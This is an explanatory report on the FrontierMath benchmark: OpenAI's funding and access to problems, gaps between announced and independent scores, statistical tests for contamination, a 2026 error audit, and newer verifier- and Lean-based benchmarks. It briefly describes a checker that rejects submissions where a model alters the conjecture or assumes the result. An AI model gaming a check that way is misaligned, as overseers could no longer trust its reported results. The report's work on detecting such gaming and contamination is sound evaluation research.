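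Equal access would have been fairer to Google and Anthropic, but worse for contributors who did not want to help any developer. More people would also have had access to the problems, creating more opportunities for a leak.

Several writers would rather change who pays for AI tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund the most demanding ones as a public good, with legal protection from the companies being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, recommends sustained investment in evaluation outside the leading AI companies, with strict controls on who can see withheld problems. It names Epoch AI among the organisations that already do some of this work. FrontierMath shows why the controls matter as much as who builds the test, because an outside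 nonprofit built it and OpenAI could still read most of the answers.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Evaluators could adopt this rule much sooner than public money could be arranged. Under the rule, Epoch AI could have listed o3's score as unverified on the day OpenAI announced it.

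## What later tests and contracts showed, 2025–2026

Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI released the model. o3 scored about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had announced in December 2024. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that the December score came from a pre-release version, so the new test could neither confirm nor refute it.

A similar gap had already appeared for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 post by a former olympiad medallist working at the European AI Office, compared OpenAI's figure with Epoch AI's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. In Epoch AI's own test, the model solved 11%.

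### Why the scores differed

Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest explanations. OpenAI might have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, the software that sets a model's prompt, tools and limits. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap for o3. In December, it solved about 45 of 180 problems. If those 45 all stayed in the larger set and o3 failed every added problem, it would still score 45 out of 290, or about 15.5%.

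Computing power probably explains much of the rest. In a comment on the March post, Glazer wrote that OpenAI's results came from far longer reasoning than users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. OpenAI's December chart fits this explanation, because the darker part of o3's bar, probably its score from a single attempt, reached only about 7%, below Epoch AI's 10%.

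These gaps do not by themselves show contamination. A model that had learned the answers in training would score higher whether Epoch AI or OpenAI ran the test. Contamination could explain the o3 gap only if the December version had learned answers that the released version had not.

Tuning is harder to rule out, because OpenAI could have adjusted its private scaffold until it did well on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's tests would not include that benefit. A FrontierMath contributor who commented on the post thought OpenAI was probably improving its models against the benchmark, at least indirectly, but offered no direct evidence.

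### Problems OpenAI has and problems it lacks

The holdout set allows a better test for contamination, within a single run of one model. In March 2025 the same contributor could find no published results from such a test. The contributor had at first misunderstood the name of Epoch AI's main problem set, which ends in "private". The 290 problems in that set are hidden from the public, but OpenAI can read all of them.

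Epoch AI later published comparisons for three OpenAI models. *FrontierMath Tier 4* covered GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covered GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covered GPT-5.4 Pro. The GPT-5 Pro figures combine two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
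| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) |

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, as one would expect if access helped. By chance alone, that gap has a standard deviation of

√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.075

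or 7.5 points. Even if access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. Epoch AI is therefore right that the gap is not statistically significant.

However, the test is weak. The result is compatible with no advantage, but also with one as large as 25 points. If access raised the score by 10 points, a comparison of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 holdout problems, so testing more non-holdout problems would hardly reduce it.

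Tier 4 is a smaller but cleaner test, because Epoch AI gave OpenAI neither the statements of its 20 holdout problems nor their solutions. OpenAI has the statements of the 53 holdout problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could pay people to solve them, as Romer objected. OpenAI's servers do receive the Tier 4 statements during a test, as when Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

All three models did better on the holdout set, the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on problems available to its developer. That is correct, but the result is a little strange. If the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, ten or more of the model's fifteen correct answers would fall in the holdout set only about one time in fifty.

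The holdout problems may be easier than the ones OpenAI had, which could hide a benefit from access. The other two models' results don't rule this out, because those models attempted the same problems. Splitting a Google or Anthropic model's scores in the same way would help check this, since neither company had the problems. Epoch AI's three posts gave the split only for OpenAI's models.

The problems that GPT-5.4 Pro failed are stronger evidence against memorisation. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 Tier 4 problems, and the model failed 21 of them. It also failed about 114 of the 237 Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. A model that had memorised the solutions would have done far better, whichever group was easier. This makes large-scale memorisation very unlikely, but a few leaked answers or some tuning could still have gone unnoticed.

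GPT-5.2 Pro also passed a small test of whether it could go beyond a known answer. It solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, and then solved a harder version that Hass suggested.

A correct answer can overstate a model's ability even without a leak from OpenAI. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. The preprint let the model skip much of the intended work. This was not cheating, because Epoch AI allows models to search the literature.

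### The 2026 audit

All of these comparisons used a benchmark with far more errors than was known at the time. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 42% of the original 350 problems, and 338 remain.

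In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written but got no credit because their answers did not match the recorded one.

Before the June correction, GPT-5.5 had scored about 35% on Tier 4, solving 17 of 48 unpublished problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the new version. The audit corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If GPT-5.5 still solved the same 17 problems and also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. The correction could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, and ordinary variation between runs could explain the rest.

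The faulty answers also offer a way to look for contamination. A model that works out a problem correctly is unlikely to give the same wrong number as an old answer file, but a model that has memorised the file would. Epoch AI could search its records of old runs for such matches. A few might occur because a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, but many matches confined to problems whose solutions OpenAI had would be hard to explain without contamination.

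OpenAI also had a role in the audit. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with the company. A sponsor could benefit from corrections that favour its own models, so it matters who chooses them and how. The new scores show no obvious favouritism, since an Anthropic model soon scored well above GPT-5.5.

### High scores without access

That model, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 on Epoch AI's standard scaffold, according to The Decoder, putting it 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Tier 4. Anthropic had no access to the unpublished problems beyond what its servers received during tests. A developer can therefore get a very high score without OpenAI's access.

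Access could still have helped OpenAI despite this result. The two companies differ in training methods, computing power and data, so other advantages could have helped Anthropic more. Fable 5 also came long after o3, so its result cannot show how OpenAI got its score in 2024.

OpenAI has since regained the lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for its new model, against 87.8% for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The new score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. OpenAI does not have all 41, so Epoch AI presumably ran at least part of the test. If so, GPT-6 Astra solved all the holdout problems still in Tier 4, or all but one, and OpenAI's access to the other problems would not explain that result. But when a model solves nearly every problem, its scores on the holdout problems and the ones OpenAI has can't differ measurably, so Tier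 4 is now almost useless for detecting a small advantage from access.

An outside test with new problems is further evidence that such abilities are real. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. Thirty expert reviewers graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system academics built around it solved nine.

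### What Epoch AI now discloses

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI has largely kept its January 2025 promise of disclosure. It discloses OpenAI's funding and access on its page of Tier 4 scores, and in its GPT-5.4 post it specified how many problems and solutions OpenAI could see in each part of the benchmark. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, repeats the funding notice and notes that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

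Epoch AI also keeps a public list of its funders and clients, although it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The entries for OpenAI include the audit, the original benchmark and work on a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Google DeepMind is listed for model evaluations, a joint report and a 2026 test of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. The list also includes model evaluations for Elon Musk's xAI and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

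The list gives dollar amounts for most donors but not for clients, so readers can see that OpenAI remains a client but not how much income Epoch AI would lose if OpenAI left. Epoch AI has a large source of income elsewhere, a $22.7 million grant that Coefficient Giving made in October 2026.

In July 2025, xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits, but it did not control the result. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and was more open than it could have been about FrontierMath in November 2024. It published a Tier 4 score of 2% and reported that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems, most of which would have counted as wrong.

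OpenAI still has exclusive access to the original problems. Epoch AI takes some care over where it sends them. It ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another provider's servers "for data security", which was possible only because DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run.

### Benchmarks without an answer key

Epoch AI made different arrangements for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI developed this benchmark independently and is its sole owner. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the benchmark's problems, so there are no existing solutions to leak.

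Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding whole numbers that satisfy a difficult equation, for example, may take a new idea, but a computer can check them by putting them into the equation. Epoch AI includes a solution in its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

Any company can buy access to the verifiers, but at the July launch only OpenAI had done so. OpenAI can therefore check its models' attempts in-house as often as it likes, while a rival without access must ask Epoch AI or write its own checks. This is a smaller advantage than having an answer key, because a verifier does not reveal how to solve a problem, but it could still help a developer tune its models or look for weaknesses in the checks. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence rather than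 proof, which is one reason to have a mathematician review the result.

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, removes the need for private verifiers too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch AI published the statements and the code for running the test. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

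A separate program compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture and rejects it if the model has changed the statement or a definition, or assumed the result. The full check then runs outside the environment where the model worked. Anyone can check a proof this way, even if they don't trust Epoch AI or the company that built the model.

In the first run, each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, two of them from Anthropic, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch AI had initially calculated its spending using an older model's prices. The recalculated cost was $405, over the limit, so Epoch AI did not count the result. Because the budget was public, readers could check this decision, which lowered the score of a client's model.

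Requiring a formal proof can make a model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, which took 1.2 million lines of code to express in Lean. Most of that code went to proving a known result that Lean's library lacked.

Contamination also becomes possible once someone publishes a solution. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained on all 17 solutions, that would leave 51 problems.

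Developers can still tune their models against a public benchmark, but now all of them can. The best of many model versions could still score higher through luck. But an invalid proof can't pass the check by luck, and a proof of an open conjecture is a new mathematical result no matter how many attempts it took.
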